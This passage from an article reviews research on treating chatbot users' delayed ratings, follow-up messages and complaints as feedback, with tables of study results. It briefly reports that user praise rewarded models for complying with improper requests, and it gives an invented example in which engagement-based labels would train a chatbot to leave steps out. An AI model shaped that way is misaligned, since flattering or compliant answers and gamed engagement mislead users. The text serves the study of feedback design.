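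*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed questions on real conversations. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. It asked them to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on subjects such as travel and homework, and asked again when they opened an email that seemed to be about the same matter. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

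Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs and fell in 32 of those. The average drop across the pairs was 0.38 points on a five-point scale. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Ratings of relevance moved in both directions and ratings of clarity only fell, but a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down would have combined these qualities into one rating.

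The evidence is thin, though. The drop in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities, so one such result could easily be due to chance. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, but that result missed significance, probably because the changes came from only a few people. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without an email in between. One participant said that the repeated questions made them more suspicious of the chatbot's affirming manner, so some of the decline may come from being asked again.

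A delayed question also brings back selective nonresponse, because people who were disappointed may have stopped using the chatbot by the time it appears. When a product does longer tasks, the delay may occur naturally. Cursor usually receives a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but it expects feedback to become rarer and clearer as its coding assistant works alone for longer, because users will be judging a finished result.

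### Reading the next message

The user's next message can serve as feedback without any question. Google's developers revealed an opinion of the company's coding assistant in their follow-up prompts about 13 times as often as they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Nam and colleagues used software to label these prompts, and it probably missed many more opinions. Human reviewers agreed with only 75% of its neutral labels. If the other 25% of those prompts did express an opinion, the software missed more than twice as many opinions as it found.

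How much feedback a developer finds depends heavily on how feedback is defined. Three research teams searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for feedback. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label it. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi read a small sample themselves.

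| | What the team counted | Share containing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Conversations with several turns | 12.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Follow-up messages | 18% |
| Liu and colleagues | Second messages in 34 conversations | 88% |

Liu and colleagues counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues treated relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement and counted them as positive. A message like "What about the second step?" could therefore be negative feedback in the first dataset and positive in the second.

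### Complaints as training data

Liu and colleagues also tested whether such feedback improves a chatbot. The simplest method, KTO, used only the praise and complaints. In the other methods, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new answers for two small models to imitate. The table shows the results for conversations from WildChat. MT-Bench uses short questions written by researchers, and WildBench uses longer requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

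| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints only (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, but written to address the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

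Training a model to address the complaints gave the best results on the short questions and much worse results on the realistic ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that such a model learns to guess at wishes the user hasn't stated, which hurts when instructions are already clear. They also found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for complying with improper requests. That praise is sincere, so better labelling wouldn't remove it.

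In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual tests hide this. They had a large and a small model revise flawed answers, with and without the user's complaint, and measured how often the revision fixed the problem.

| | Small model, without complaint | Small model, with complaint | Large model, without complaint | Large model, with complaint |
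|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors planted by the researchers | 43% | 78% | 86% | 96% |
| Complaints from real conversations | 26% | 53% | 70% | 89% |

They then asked a language model to choose the better revision in cases where only the one written with the complaint had fixed the problem. For real complaints, it chose the fixed answer 54% of the time when the small model had written both revisions and 34% when the large model had. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that complaints make answers worse.

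The figures for planted errors are more trustworthy than those for real complaints. The automatic check of whether a problem was fixed agreed well with people on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). The judge's bias can't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results, because they used the same judge for both benchmarks and saw gains on one of them.

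Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded about half of the real complaints because these expressed a personal preference, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and mentions being vegan only after getting it. A chatbot trained on such complaints might learn that every pasta recipe should be vegan. Liu and colleagues didn't filter complaints this way, which may explain some of their poor results.

Peng and colleagues had more success by filtering heavily and training a reward model. They dropped all messages without clear feedback, kept 186,000 examples, and sorted them into four levels from rejection to explicit satisfaction. Their eight-billion-parameter reward model scored 69.7% on a test of choosing correct answers over wrong ones that are presented more attractively. Two 70-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary comparisons scored 47.8% and 54.0%. On an older general test, Peng's model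 scored 86%, below their 94% and 95%. For the same amount of data, feedback from more users produced a better model.

The results also depended on a tiny number of labels. Users often object when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such complaints, or 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, the four-billion-parameter version of the reward model preferred a justified refusal in 29% of cases, down from 90%, but preferred a helpful answer to a harmless request in 97%, up from 72%. The correction therefore seems to have raised the model's scores for refusals in general.

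### Satisfied users leave

Follow-up messages are far more negative about chatbots than thumbs ratings are. In Peng and colleagues' sample, 17% of the messages were negative and 1% were positive, whereas about 80% of Claude's thumbs ratings are positive. By the formula from the sensitivity analysis, if 80% of the users in that sample were satisfied, dissatisfied users were 68 times as likely as satisfied users to say how they felt. If half were satisfied, dissatisfied users were 17 times as likely to do so.

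The sample also excludes people who didn't reply to the model's answer. In Google's data, a third of conversations had only one prompt, so there was no reaction to read. Some of those developers had what they needed, and others had given up. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) describes failures in which the user sends no further message even though their goal is unresolved. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes users who thank the AI for an answer they don't realise is wrong.

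This selection can make a less useful answer score higher. In this invented example, answer A resolves the user's question immediately, while answer B leaves out a step, so many satisfied users come back to ask about it. The developer counts these follow-up questions as positive engagement.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 100 |
| Satisfied users | 80 | 70 |
| Positive follow-ups | 4 | 28 |
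| Negative follow-ups | 10 | 15 |
| Positive share of follow-ups | 29% | 65% |

Training on these labels would teach the chatbot to leave things out. If the developer instead counted the questions as complaints, the chatbot might learn to give every user too much detail.

Cursor's assistant had learned to issue broken commands because Cursor discarded examples containing them from training. Cursor solved this by counting those examples as failures. A chatbot company can't count every missing rating as a failure, because users often leave without rating a successful conversation. It would have to survey a random sample of the users who left without rating.
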